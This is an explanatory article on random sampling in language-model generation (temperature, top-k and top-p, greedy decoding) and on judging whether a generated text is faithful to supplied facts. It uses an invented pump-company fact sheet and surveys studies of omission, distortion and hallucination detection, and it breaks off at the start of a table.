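# Randomness in language-model generation and the limits of faithfulness in a single pass

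## How a language model draws one text from many possible ones

A large language model is a program that developers train on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives, which is called the prompt. The program writes its continuation in small pieces and usually picks each piece by a random draw, so the same prompt submitted twice tends to yield two different texts. This variation is harmless and often wanted in a poem or a list of ideas. It matters more when the text has to pass on facts from the prompt, as when someone turns a data sheet into an article or a patient's notes into a discharge letter. Most of the possible texts may carry over every fact intact, while a few drop or change one. Someone who runs the prompt once sees only one of these texts.

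### Tokens, scores and temperature

A language model builds text from small pieces called tokens. A token may be a whole word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a space. Each model has a fixed vocabulary, typically of tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. Before adding each new token, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary.

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) sets out the full arithmetic behind a token's score. The network condenses all the text so far into one list of numbers, the context list, which is usually a few thousand entries long. Every token in the vocabulary has its own list of the same length, which stays fixed once training ends. To compute a token's score, the network multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products, and adds a constant that belongs to the token. Because the context list changes with the text, the same token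 can score high after one sentence and low after another. The network builds the context list with a mechanism called attention, which combines information from earlier positions in the text. This is how a figure on line 12 of a data sheet can raise the score of the right number 600 words into an article.

Scores (engineers call them logits) can be negative and do not add up to anything in particular. A formula called the softmax turns them into probabilities:

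$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and $T$ is the temperature, a positive number set from outside the network.

Suppose an article about a manufacturer has got as far as "The company", and suppose, to keep the sums short, that the vocabulary holds only three tokens: "makes" with a score of 2, "builds" with 1 and "produces" with 0. At $T = 1$ the exponentials are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which add up to 11.107, and dividing each by the total gives 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Other temperatures give other probabilities from the same three scores:

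| Temperature | "makes" | "builds" | "produces" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.506 | 0.307 | 0.186 |
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| 0.5 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 |
| 0.1 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | about 0.000000002 |

What the temperature does is easiest to see in the ratio of two probabilities, $p_i/p_j = \exp((z_i - z_j)/T)$. "Makes" leads "builds" by one point. At $T = 1$ that lead makes it 2.7 times as likely, at 0.5 it makes it 7.4 times as likely, and at 0.1 about 22,000 times. The ranking never changes, only the size of the advantage. At exactly zero the formula would divide by zero, so software treats that setting as a special case and simply takes the highest-scoring token, a procedure that goes by the name of greedy decoding. (Repeated runs can still differ at temperature zero, for reasons that have nothing to do with the draw.)

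When the temperature is above zero, the program draws the next token at random. The three probabilities for $T = 1$ divide a line from 0 to 1 into segments: "makes" covers 0 to 0.665, "builds" covers 0.665 to 0.910, and "produces" covers the rest. The program generates a random number between 0 and 1 and takes the token whose segment contains it. A draw of 0.31 gives "makes", and 0.72 gives "builds". A deterministic algorithm generates the number, so an engineer who controls its starting value and every other condition of the run can get the same token again. The choice is random for the person who typed the prompt because nothing in the prompt determines it.

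### Cutting off the unlikely tokens

The three-token example leaves out a problem that arises with a real vocabulary. Besides a handful of sensible continuations, a real vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens that make no sense in that position. Each has a tiny probability, but together they add up, so a program that draws from the full list will occasionally pick one over the course of a long text. Two rules are widely used to prevent this.

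Top-k sampling keeps the $k$ most likely tokens, sets the probabilities of the rest to zero and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one. With $k = 2$ and $T = 1$, "produces" is removed from the example, and "makes" and "builds" rise to 0.731 and 0.269. Top-p sampling, also known as nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose total probability reaches a threshold $p$. With $p = 0.85$, it keeps one token at $T = 0.5$, two at $T = 1$ (where "makes" alone reaches only 0.665) and all three at $T = 2$.

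Top-p keeps more tokens when the probability is spread over many of them and fewer when it is concentrated on a few. Dozens of verbs could follow "The company", but hardly any digits could follow "founded in 19". *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) introduced the rule with this argument. A small fixed $k$ makes the text bland wherever many words would fit. If $k is large, wrong tokens get in wherever only one or two fit, and rescaling then raises their probability.

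How much the choice of rule matters depends heavily on the temperature. In *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)*, Roush, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) counted how many tokens each rule kept at each step while ten models wrote long texts. Top-p with a threshold of 0.9 kept a median of 2 tokens at temperature 1 and about 90,000 at temperature 2. The jump is so large because common software applies the temperature before the cutoff, so the cutoff works on probabilities that the temperature has already flattened. In one test, models worked as coding agents, repairing faults in real software. At temperature 1, the agents fixed between 33 and 37 per cent of the faults, whichever rule they used. At temperature 2, agents using top-p or top-k fixed none out of 100.

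Few people would generate an article at temperature 2, so the median at temperature 1 is more relevant to ordinary use. That median is 2, which means that at half or more of the steps, the rule leaves at most two tokens to choose from. Much of a text is therefore nearly determined, and the randomness comes from the steps where the wording or the order of the material is still open.

### Why not always take the likeliest token?

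The case against greedy decoding dates from the generation of models before chatbots. Holtzman and colleagues had GPT-2 Large, a 2019 OpenAI model that is tiny by present standards, continue the openings of web pages. They generated 5,000 passages of at most 200 tokens with each decoding method and counted how many ended in a loop, with the same phrase appearing at least three times in a row. Greedy decoding ended in a loop in 73.66 per cent of passages, compared with 0.36 per cent for nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.95 and 0.28 per cent for passages by human writers.

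Part of the explanation is a feedback loop. Each time a phrase recurs, the model assigns a higher probability to its coming again, so a procedure that always takes the top token keeps repeating it. The other part is that people do not often write the most predictable next word, which Holtzman and colleagues conjecture is because we avoid stating the obvious. Text made up only of predictable words therefore reads as dull even before it starts to loop. The researchers measured predictability using perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model would have to be picking from at each step for the text to be as surprising as it is. Human text had a perplexity of about 12, and greedy text 1.5. Sampling from the full vocabulary made the text too unpredictable, with a perplexity of nearly 23 and a good deal of gibberish. Nucleus sampling, at about 13, came closest to the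 human figure among the methods they compared.

These results all concern open-ended writing. Holtzman and colleagues distinguish it from tasks that rework the input under constraints, such as translation, summarisation and turning data into prose. In those tasks the input narrows what can come next, so repetition is less of a problem. Writing an article from a fact sheet more or less belongs with them. The 74 per cent figure, though a sound record of those results, is therefore a poor guide to how greedy decoding would do on such an article.

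The advice against greedy decoding is still given for models much newer than GPT-2, though. The usage notes in NVIDIA's *Qwen3 8B Instruct*, which cover an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, rule it out because it can lead to "endless repetitions". The hosting company mittwald gives its customers the same warning about the newer Qwen3.5, and for general tasks it recommends using temperature 1.0, top-p 0.95 and top-k 20 together.

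Users of some of the leading commercial models can no longer choose these settings. Starting with Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Google's service ignores all three, and for future models it will reject requests that include them. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave them out, and AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* states that the preceding model accepts a temperature of 1.0 or none at all. People who write with these models therefore get text drawn at the provider's chosen setting and can't turn the temperature down, which is the first remedy most people think of.

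### From one token to a whole text

After drawing a token, the program appends it to the text so far and runs the network again on the longer text. If it drew "builds", the network computes the next token's scores from a context ending in "The company builds". If a second run drew "makes", its next scores come from a different context, and the two runs never have identical input again. Most such differences lead to the same content in other words. Some lead to a different order of paragraphs, or to a sentence with room for a detail that its counterpart in the other run could not fit.

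The probability of a complete text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the prompt and all the tokens before it:

$$P(w_1, \dots, w_n \mid \text{prompt}) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(w_t \mid \text{prompt}, w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

Greedy decoding therefore does not always find the most likely text. Say an article can open with "The" (probability 0.6) or "Founded" (0.4). After "The", many sentences are possible, and the most likely has a probability of 0.3. After "Founded", few are possible, and the most likely has a probability of 0.9. Greedy decoding picks "The", so its sentence has a probability of at most 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, while the best sentence starting with "Founded" has 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. Searching through all the alternatives is not feasible. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ different continuations of just 20 tokens.

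Any particular text of some length is also extremely improbable. If the tokens in a 1,200-token article had a typical probability of 0.9 each, the whole article would have a probability of around 10⁻⁵⁵. But users need an article with certain properties, not one exact article. The combined probability of all the articles that have a given property, such as stating the year of the company's founding correctly, can be very close to one even though each of those articles is extremely improbable.

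The prompt, the model and the sampling settings together determine a probability distribution over whole texts, and the reader sees one draw from it. In *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, Aboulalaâ (2026) treats a language model as such a distribution, a probability measure on sequences of tokens, and cautions that high probability "means typical, not correct". Good facts in the prompt shift the distribution, often very strongly, towards texts that agree with them, but the sampling procedure does not compare the finished text with the prompt.

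### The single pass, and an example

A single pass is one generation from one prompt, used without anyone checking it against the prompt, asking for a second draft or picking the best of several. It is also called one-shot generation, which is easily confused with one-shot prompting, the practice of putting one worked example of the task in the prompt. The prompt for a single pass can contain any number of examples, or none.

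Many current models write out their reasoning before the answer, sometimes at a length of thousands of tokens, and the user may not see it. This reasoning is still part of the pass. As Hydari and Iqbal point out, the program generates the tokens of a reasoning trace in the same way as the rest, so the trace adds more draws. A model may well correct a mistake while reasoning, but it may do so in one run and not in another.

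The later calculations all use the following invented case. The press officer of a company that makes industrial pumps has a sheet of 40 facts about the firm. Some are simple, such as that it opened in 1987 and has 412 employees. Others are easier to distort, such as that revenue fell from €64 million to €61 million in 2025, that a second plant will open in 2028 if the city grants a permit, and that the finance director is leaving in March while the chief executive is staying. The officer pastes the sheet into a prompt and asks for a 900-word article that states all 40 facts correctly, and the article fails if even one is missing or wrong.

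A 900-word article covering 40 facts has 22 or 23 words per fact, too few to give each one a paragraph. The model has to combine several facts into a sentence, order them and connect them, and it can do this acceptably in an enormous number of ways. One article might open with the founding and another with the fall in revenue, but the officer runs the prompt once and gets only one of the possible articles.

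## What it means for a text to be faithful to supplied facts

A text is faithful if it agrees with the facts supplied for it, and factually accurate if it agrees with the world. It can be either without being the other. Suppose the pump company opened in 1986, but the officer's sheet mistakenly lists 1987. An article that gives 1987 is faithful but inaccurate. An article that gives 1986, perhaps because the correct year was in the model's training data, is accurate but unfaithful.

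Researchers often call any departure from the source a hallucination, although they also use the word for false statements that a model makes from memory. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) drew this distinction in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, using one-sentence summaries of BBC news articles. One article described the choice of a candidate for mayor of London without mentioning the year of the election. A model's summary correctly put it in 2016, but the date came from outside the article. Maynez and colleagues considered such additions acceptable if they improve the summary, and noted that the field had no consensus on this. But when their annotators checked the additions that nobody could infer from the articles, over 90 per cent were false.

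Those models date from 2020, but newer ones still sometimes use their own knowledge instead of the input. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) gave nine open models small sets of facts, some deliberately falsified, and told them to use only those facts and keep every value. Given 2013 as the year of the Battle of White Mountain, Llama 4 Scout wrote 1620, the true year. The falsified facts made little difference on average, lowering the faithfulness score by 0.05 on a scale from 1 to 5. For the press officer, a silent correction is still an error even when the model is right, because the officer can't tell it from an accidental change and mistakes in the sheet should be corrected in the sheet itself.

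### Three kinds of error

An omission is a supplied fact that should be in the text but is missing, such as the company's headcount of 412 if the article never mentions it. A distortion is a supplied fact that appears with its meaning changed, for instance if the article says revenue rose from €61 million to €64 million. An unsupported addition is a statement with no basis in the sheet, such as "revenue fell because of weak demand abroad" when the sheet gives no reason for the fall.

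Maynez and colleagues distinguish intrinsic hallucinations, which misrepresent material from the source, from extrinsic hallucinations, which add material that is not in the source. These correspond roughly to distortions and additions. Their scheme does not cover omissions, because annotators marked faulty words in the summary and could not mark words that were missing.

### Hard cases

If the article rounds the sheet's 412 employees to "more than 400", it says nothing false, but a reader can't recover the exact number. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026), a study of omissions in meeting summaries, counts it as an omission when "nearly three quarters" of primary schools becomes "a large share". By that standard, "more than 400" omits the headcount, though many editors would accept it. Rounding can also distort the facts. If both revenue figures become "about €60 million",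 the article no longer shows that revenue fell. Whoever sets the task has to specify how much precision the article must keep.

Deleting a qualifier can distort a claim even when every remaining word comes from the source. According to the sheet, a second plant will open in 2028 if the city grants a permit. This does not support "a second plant will open in 2028". Changing "may reduce pain" to "reduces pain", or describing a drug approved "in adults" simply as approved, is a distortion for the same reason. A deletion is harmless in this respect if the source still supports the words that are left. For example, without "in 2025", the sentence about revenue is less informative but still follows from the sheet.

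Human writers drop qualifiers too. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) compared clinicians' notes with consultation transcripts and found "i think you've got a little contusion" recorded as a definite diagnosis. Evaluators also differ in how much overstatement they accept. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), GPT-5.2 flagged 12 claims that a human annotator had accepted, which the researchers attributed to the model's stricter treatment of overstatement.

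A sentence can be unfaithful even when each fact in it is correct. "With revenue down to €61 million, the finance director is leaving in March" implies that the fall in revenue led to the director's departure, which the sheet does not support. Someone who checks each fact separately will miss this error.

**A correct inference.** The sheet does not state that revenue fell by just under 5 per cent, but this follows from the two figures (3/64 is 4.7 per cent). Maynez and colleagues do not count anything inferable from the source as a hallucination. *Improving Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization with Contrast Candidate Generation and Selection* (2021) has a similar example, a summary that correctly mentions three fugitives although the number appears nowhere in the source. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) instead counts unstated content among "benign" hallucinations if logical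 reasoning supports it and readers would welcome it. A practical test is whether the inference needs anything besides the sheet. The percentage needs only arithmetic, but "nearly forty years in business" needs today's date, and "a long-established firm" needs an opinion about what counts as long.

If the officer asks for a 100-word summary, most of the 40 facts have to go, and leaving them out is not an error. A measure that requires every fact to be kept will misjudge such a summary. *Focus On Facts* (2026) trained a model to score the similarity of two texts, rewarding near-complete retention of facts, and then tested it on 1,600 news summaries that experts had rated for consistency with their sources. The correlation between the model's scores and the ratings was 0.02, down from 0.21 before the training. The paper suggests that the model may penalise faithful summaries for leaving facts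 out.

### Omission needs a decision about what belongs

A reader can identify a distortion by comparing a sentence with its source, but to identify an omission, the reader must also judge whether the missing fact belonged in the text. In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) built this judgment into a system that looks for omissions in AI-written summaries of hospital stays. They separate salience (whether a sentence from the patient's notes belongs in the summary) from coverage (whether the summary contains it). An omission is a sentence that is salient but not covered.

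The system estimates salience with a model trained on summaries that clinicians had written for 5,000 past admissions. The model predicts which sentences in a patient's notes a clinician would draw on, and the system picks the 100 most salient. A language model then labels each sentence 2 if the summary states it directly, 1 if the summary contains something related but lacks a detail such as a value or a date, and 0 if the summary has nothing on it. The system reports only the sentences labelled 0. In a trial on 25 summaries, about 50 per cent of the labels were 2, 25 per cent were 1 and 25 per cent were 0. "More than 400 employees" would presumably get a 1 and count as covered, whereas Karkehabadi and colleagues would call it an omission. Because a quarter of the sentences were labelled 1, the stricter convention could double the number of omissions for the same summaries.

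Two clinicians then reviewed OmitEHR's ten top-ranked candidates for each summary, 250 in all. At least one clinician confirmed 141 as real omissions, and both confirmed 71. A comparison system, which used a general language model to rate importance, did worse, with 83 confirmed by at least one clinician and 17 by both. The clinicians' agreement on the OmitEHR candidates had a kappa of 0.43, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. At least one clinician rejected 179 of these candidates, and unimportance was a reason given for 146 of them. The trial can't show how many omissions OmitEHR missed, since the clinicians reviewed only what it had reported.

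A written standard seems to help models agree on which facts are important. When Fox and colleagues had two language models grade the importance of the same medical facts without one, kappa was 0.18. With a written rubric it was 0.66, but the pair of models and the set of facts had also changed, so the rubric may not explain the whole increase. The press officer avoids the problem because the rule that all 40 facts must appear settles what belongs before the model starts writing.

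### Atomic facts and the two directions of checking

A checker (a model, a program or a person that compares a text with the supplied facts) usually starts by splitting the text into atomic facts, which are statements with one piece of information each. The instructions in *FactReasoner* (2025), a method for assessing long answers, are typical. Each statement has to stand on its own, with names in place of pronouns. It may not add anything to the text, and it must keep any mistakes the text contains. Take this sentence from an article:

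> The company, which opened in 1987 and has 412 employees, saw its revenue fall from €64 million to €61 million in 2025.

It gives at least three atomic facts, one each for the opening, the headcount and the fall in revenue. A stricter checker might split the last into a starting figure, a final figure and a year. Facts have no natural smallest unit, so any score such as "97 per cent of facts correct" depends partly on how the checker divided the text.

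Splitting a text into claims can also go wrong. *Molecular Facts* (2024) examined the step that makes each claim stand on its own and found that a simple method added unnecessary facts to 9.6 per cent of claims, and a more careful one to 1.7 per cent. If such a claim fails the check, it is unclear which part is wrong. Lin and colleagues worked with whole sentences instead, partly because a model that splits clinical notes can lose or alter details.

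The comparison can then run in either direction. Going from text to source, the checker takes each statement in the article and looks for support on the sheet, which finds distortions and additions. Going from source to text, it takes each fact on the sheet and looks for it in the article, which finds omissions. Each direction has its own score:

$$\text{support} = \frac{\text{statements in the article that the sheet supports}}{\text{all statements in the article}}$$

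$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{required facts that the article states correctly}}{\text{all required facts}}$$

For example, an article written from 40 supplied facts might contain 50 atomic statements. One reverses the change in revenue, another invents a reason for it, and the headcount is missing. Support is 48/50, or 0.96. Coverage is 38/40, or 0.95, because the article misses both the headcount and the correct change in revenue. A distorted fact therefore tends to lower both scores, and a checker has to match the two findings to avoid counting one error twice. Neither score is enough by itself. An article that stated only one correct fact would have perfect support but a coverage of 1/40.

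A text can be misleading even when every fact in it is correct. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, found that models such as Llama-chat wrote paragraphs that combined verifiable facts about different people or things as if they were about one. FActScore, a widely used measure that checks each fact separately, rated these paragraphs too highly. When Chiang and Lee corrected the measure for mixed-up identities, the scores of four open models fell by more than 10 per cent. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (2025) extends the point to stories, using test texts that misrepresent what happened although each claim is correct. A check for faithfulness therefore needs to cover how a text connects its facts as well as the facts themselves.

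### Why omissions are harder to detect

A checker can compare a distorted phrase with the source, but when a fact is omitted, every sentence left in the text may be accurate. Fox and colleagues, who work for a company that sells AI evaluation, measured how much this difference affects language models used as checkers. They corrected medical notes to match the transcripts, then made 500 copies with one error each. A checker succeeded if it scored the flawed copy below the clean one, so guessing would give 0.5. Eight checker designs reached 0.79 to 0.94 when the error was an added or altered fact, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when a fact was missing. The models could not reason at length, so these figures describe quick checks rather than the best a model can do.

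Asking "is anything missing?" gives a model nothing specific to look for. Fox and colleagues improved detection by having the checker list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. When the checker saw one note and no clean copy, as in ordinary use, the best of the scored open-question designs caught 8.3 per cent of omissions and raised false alarms on 6.5 per cent of clean notes. Listing and checking in separate steps caught 24.6 per cent, with 2.7 per cent false alarms. A prompt that did both at once caught 36.9 per cent, with 6.2 per cent false alarms, so even that prompt missed most omissions. Both listing methods failed when the main statement of a fact was gone but another passage still repeated it. The press officer has an easier task than a clinic because the sheet is already a list, and nobody has to extract it from a conversation.

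Karkehabadi and colleagues tried to detect omissions without reading the summary for meaning at all. Their method changes one fact in the source, keeps the summary as it is, and measures how much less probable the summary becomes:

$$\Delta = \ell(S \mid X) - \ell(S \mid X')$$

Here $S$ is the summary, $X$ the source, $X'$ the altered source, and $\ell$ the average log-probability a language model assigns to the summary's tokens. If an article contains "412 employees" and someone changes the number in the sheet to 530, the article becomes a much less likely continuation. If the article never mentions the headcount, the change should barely affect its likelihood. A small $\Delta$ therefore suggests that the article omits the altered fact.

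They tested this on 80 matched pairs of meeting summaries, each with one summary that included the fact in question and one that omitted it. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen summary that omits the fact gets a higher omission score than a randomly chosen one that includes it, where 0.5 is again chance. With one altered source per fact, four open models scored between 0.713 and 0.779. Averaging over up to three alterations raised this to between 0.764 and 0.825. The best method that compares texts directly reached 0.640.

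To control for wording, Karkehabadi and colleagues then rephrased the fact in the source without changing its meaning, and subtracted the effect of the rephrasing from the effect of the single alteration. The scores fell to between 0.591 and 0.624. In one case, changing "simple" to "straightforward" reversed the ranking of the two summaries. The adjusted scores cover 76 pairs and the original ones 80, but four pairs are too few to explain a drop of this size. Much of the original score evidently reflects whether the summary shares words with the source. This is a serious weakness for the method's purpose, because a good article will often put a fact in other words.

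### How well checkers agree with people

Researchers usually test an automatic checker by measuring how often it agrees with human annotators. FaithBench (Bao et al., 2024) collected summaries by ten models, chose mostly those on which the checkers of the time disagreed, and had people label them. On these deliberately hard cases, the best checker had a balanced accuracy of 58 per cent. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faulty texts a checker flags and the share of sound texts it passes, so guessing gives 50 per cent. The annotators also found the cases hard. In the first round, when they worked independently, their agreement was sometimes no better than chance.

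Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, did much better on the same material with FaithJudge. This method gives the checker other summaries of the same article, with the errors that people marked in them, before it assesses a new one. On the clear-cut cases its balanced accuracy was 84.0 per cent, against 68.8 per cent for the best method without such examples. It missed 19 per cent of the faulty summaries and wrongly flagged 13 per cent of the sound ones. When the researchers added the disputed and benign cases and counted them as faulty, balanced accuracy dropped to 77.6 per cent. FaithJudge suits leaderboards, where many models summarise the same articles, but the press officer has a new sheet and no annotated summaries of it.

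More recent checkers reach about the same level without such examples. Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, compared a large general model, gpt-6-sol, with cheaper models that only return a verdict and a probability. One of their tests used 2,675 texts that people had labelled for conflicts with the source or unsupported content. Three checkers came out almost level, with very different mistakes:

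| Checker | Balanced accuracy | Faulty texts missed | Sound texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-sol | 82.65% | 5.9% | 28.8% |
| jev | 82.53% | 20.6% | 14.4% |
| Perplexity Decider | 82.66% | 31.5% | 3.2% |

At these rates, if 10 of 100 articles contained an error, gpt-6-sol would flag about 35 articles, of which about 26 would be sound. Perplexity Decider would flag about 10, seven of them correctly, and miss three faulty articles. An officer who can reread 35 articles should prefer gpt-6-sol, but one who can't may prefer Perplexity Decider and accept that an occasional error will be published.

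The study by Kochelka and colleagues is closer to the pump company's task because its models turned structured facts into sentences. On 108 texts set aside for comparison with human judgments, Claude Opus 5's faithfulness scores agreed with the human scores at a kappa of 0.76, Kimi K3's at 0.71 and DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview's at only 0.35. The penalty for falsified input was 0.18 points when DeepSeek scored the texts and 0.05 when Kimi did. A researcher who used only DeepSeek would have reported that the models were substantially less faithful to false facts, though most of that difference came from the checker.

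Human labels are also an imperfect standard. *FaithLens* (2025) cites an earlier finding that 9.1 per cent of the examples in two standard test collections were ambiguous and 6.6 per cent were mislabelled. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) identify a more systematic problem. By the usual definition, one unsupported sentence makes a whole summary unfaithful. They had five language models judge each sentence separately, on four collections where people had given only an overall verdict. In two collections, the human verdicts matched the average of the sentence judgements better than the strict rule for all five models. In the other two, this was true for three of the five. In one collection, all five models objected to at least one sentence in 14 per cent of the summaries that people had passed. A person checked a sample of 27 of those sentences against the sources and confirmed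 that 24 were unfaithful.

People who read a whole text usually seem to pass it if most of it is right, so a checker can agree closely with their verdicts by being equally lenient. The press officer's rule is stricter, because a single wrong fact fails the article. A checker tuned to overall human verdicts may therefore pass an article that this rule would fail.

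## How a random choice leaves out or alters a fact

Random sampling can alter a supplied fact by picking one wrong token, so that the article gives the wrong founding year, such as 1986. It can also leave the fact out even when every token it picks is acceptable. The usual remedies, lowering the temperature and cutting off unlikely tokens, prevent wrong tokens much better than they prevent omissions.

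### A wrong token

Suppose an article about the pump company has reached "The company opened in 198". The sheet gives 1987, attention carries that year forward from the prompt, and "7" gets a probability of 0.995 at $T = 1$. The softmax never gives a token exactly zero, so some probability remains for other tokens. To keep the sums short, let "6" have all of the remaining 0.005. Of the runs that reach this point, one in 200 then prints 1986. (Some models write a whole year as one token, but the arithmetic is the same.)

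At $T = 1$ the odds in favour of the right digit are 199 to 1. Lowering the temperature raises those odds to the power $1/T$, so at $T = 0.7$ they become

$$\left(\frac{0.995}{0.005}\right)^{1/0.7} = 199^{1/0.7} \approx 1{,}923$$

and the wrong year appears about once in 1,900 runs. Top-p sampling with a threshold of 0.95 goes further. "7" reaches the threshold alone, so the rule discards "6", and the wrong year can't appear at all.

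With that cutoff in place, a wrong figure can only come from a step where the right token has a probability below 0.95. If the right token has 0.94 and a wrong token has 0.06, top-p keeps both and the risk stays at 6 per cent. Adding a temperature of $T = 0.7$, which is applied before the cutoff, raises 0.94 to 0.98, so the cutoff removes the wrong token. With both settings and only one wrong token, the right token needs an original probability of only about 0.89 to be certain to be chosen.

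The risk of error therefore depends on how often the right token falls that low. Similar figures close together on the sheet, such as €64 million and €61 million, might have this effect. So might a misleading earlier phrase, such as "another good year", which makes "rose" more likely. Both are plausible guesses about the pump article. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) records a case from GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that is now very old. In answering a physics question, the model had written an equation that works out at 8.9 m/s², the correct answer. At the first digit of the result, "8" had a probability of 29 per cent and "9" had 54 per cent, and the text went on to give 9.8, the familiar value for gravity on Earth. Greedy decoding gives the wrong answer here, while a random draw would sometimes have given the right one.

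A model can also distort a fact without generating a false token. After "A second plant will open in 2028", the next token might be "if", which introduces the condition about the permit, or a full stop, which leaves it out. The next sentence can still supply the condition ("The city has yet to grant a permit"), so the article is unfaithful only if the model draws the full stop and never returns to the condition.

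### Which tokens are risky to sample

In *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation*, Lee, Ping and colleagues (2022) found evidence that sampling raises error in models with no training as assistants. They had five models continue short prompts and counted the named entities (people, places, dates and the like) that did not appear in the relevant Wikipedia article. For the largest model, with 530 billion parameters, the share of such entities was 33.3 per cent with top-p at 0.9 and 20.9 per cent with greedy decoding, so more than three-fifths of the error rate remained without sampling.

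Lee and colleagues suspected that randomness does more harm late in a sentence than at the start. Nothing is false yet in "Samuel Witwer's father is", one of their examples, and the sentence becomes false only when the model adds "a Lutheran minister". They built a rule on this idea, called factual-nucleus sampling, which tightens the top-p threshold as each sentence goes on:

$$p_t = \max\{\omega,\; p\,\lambda^{t-1}\}$$

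Here $t$ is the token's position in the sentence, $p$ the starting threshold, $\lambda$ the rate of decay and $\omega$ a floor. With $p = 0.9$, $\lambda = 0.9$ and $\omega = 0.3$, the threshold is 0.9 for the first token and 0.59 for the fifth, and it reaches the floor at the twelfth. The threshold returns to 0.9 after a full stop. In a model with 1.3 billion parameters, these settings lowered the entity error from 52.4 per cent to 42.1 per cent. Greedy decoding had a slightly lower error, 39.9 per cent, but produced far more repetition.

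Part of that gain comes from having less randomness overall. But the rule also did better than ordinary top-p with lower fixed thresholds when the two produced equally varied text, which supports the idea that position matters. The rule is still a crude guide for the press officer's article, because the riskiest token in "In 1987 the company opened" is near the start.

In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) found a similar effect with questions that call for lists, such as the colours of the Olympic rings. They raised the temperature and generated five answers to each question. The models repeated themselves less, but made up more items and gave fewer correct ones. The researchers suggest that random draws skip correct answers in which the model has low confidence. Sampling passes over a token with a probability of 0.51 almost half the time, whereas greedy decoding always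 picks it. Both studies tested recall from training, and Ivgi and colleagues explicitly leave faithfulness to facts in the prompt for later work.

More recent research tries to find the risky positions directly. The probabilities alone are a poor guide, because they don't distinguish a choice between good alternatives from doubt about the right answer. An even split between "makes" and "builds" is harmless, while one between "fell" and "rose" is not. Troshin, Mohammed and colleagues (2025), in *Control the Temperature*, therefore define the risk of sampling by its consequences:

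$$\text{risk}(x) = R(x) - \mathbb{E}_{v \sim p}\big[R([x, v])\big]$$

In this formula, $x$ is the text so far and $v$ is a randomly drawn next token. $R$ is 1 if greedy decoding from a given point reaches the correct final answer, and 0 if it doesn't. If greedy decoding from $x$ would succeed, but 30 per cent of draws of $v$ lead to a wrong answer, the risk is 0.3.

One study took 100 school-level arithmetic problems that Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, had solved with greedy decoding. It examined the positions where the most likely token was a whole number. At some of these positions, a single random draw was enough to make the final answer wrong. In a problem about the cost of sports equipment, continuing the text "So the cleats cost" with 20 led to the correct total of 115, while continuing with 30 led to 105. Because the study covered only positions with numbers, it doesn't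 show that ordinary words are safer.

Troshin and colleagues then trained a small classifier to predict the risk from the model's internal state, and switched to greedy decoding wherever the predicted risk was high. On three sets of mathematics problems, this selective sampling gave a better combination of accuracy and variety than six other methods, including one that adjusts the temperature to the spread of the probabilities. The advantage was small at temperatures of 0.5 and below. Copying a figure from a sheet is easier than calculating one, so the risk at each number in the pump article is probably lower than in those problems. The idea still applies, because a few positions in the article carry most of the risk and the rest could vary freely.

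Some newer evidence suggests that temperature matters less than these studies imply. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) tested models including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 on difficult questions in law, medicine, research and programming, and report that the rate of unsupported claims was largely stable across temperature settings. This is compatible with the arithmetic above. Lowering the temperature prevents few errors when the right token already has a probability of 0.995, and it makes an error more likely when the model gives the wrong answer the highest probability.

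### A missing fact

An omission can't be traced to a single token. Suppose a model is writing an article that should include 40 facts about a company, one of which is that it has 412 employees. The model can open the article in several acceptable ways, and the random choice among them affects which paragraphs follow. Some of those paragraphs have an obvious place for the number of employees and others don't. The program stops when it draws a special token that marks the end of the text. This token becomes likely once the article has a conclusion and is about the right length, even if some of the facts are missing.

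An invented example shows how the chances combine. Suppose 26 sentences after the opening have room for the headcount, and an ordinary sentence has a 7 per cent chance of mentioning it if no earlier one has. If the article opens with the founding, one of the 26 belongs to a profile of the company, where the chance is 97 per cent. If it opens with the fall in revenue, the profile is shorter and the chance there is 75 per cent. If it opens with the finance director's departure, there is no profile and all 26 sentences are ordinary. The probability of an omission is the product of the chances that each sentence passes the fact over:

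$$0.03 \times 0.93^{25} \approx 0.005, \qquad 0.25 \times 0.93^{25} \approx 0.041, \qquad 0.93^{26} \approx 0.152$$

These three results give a small tree with one branch for each opening:

| Opening | Chance of this opening | Headcount missing after it | Share of all articles |
|---|---|---|---|
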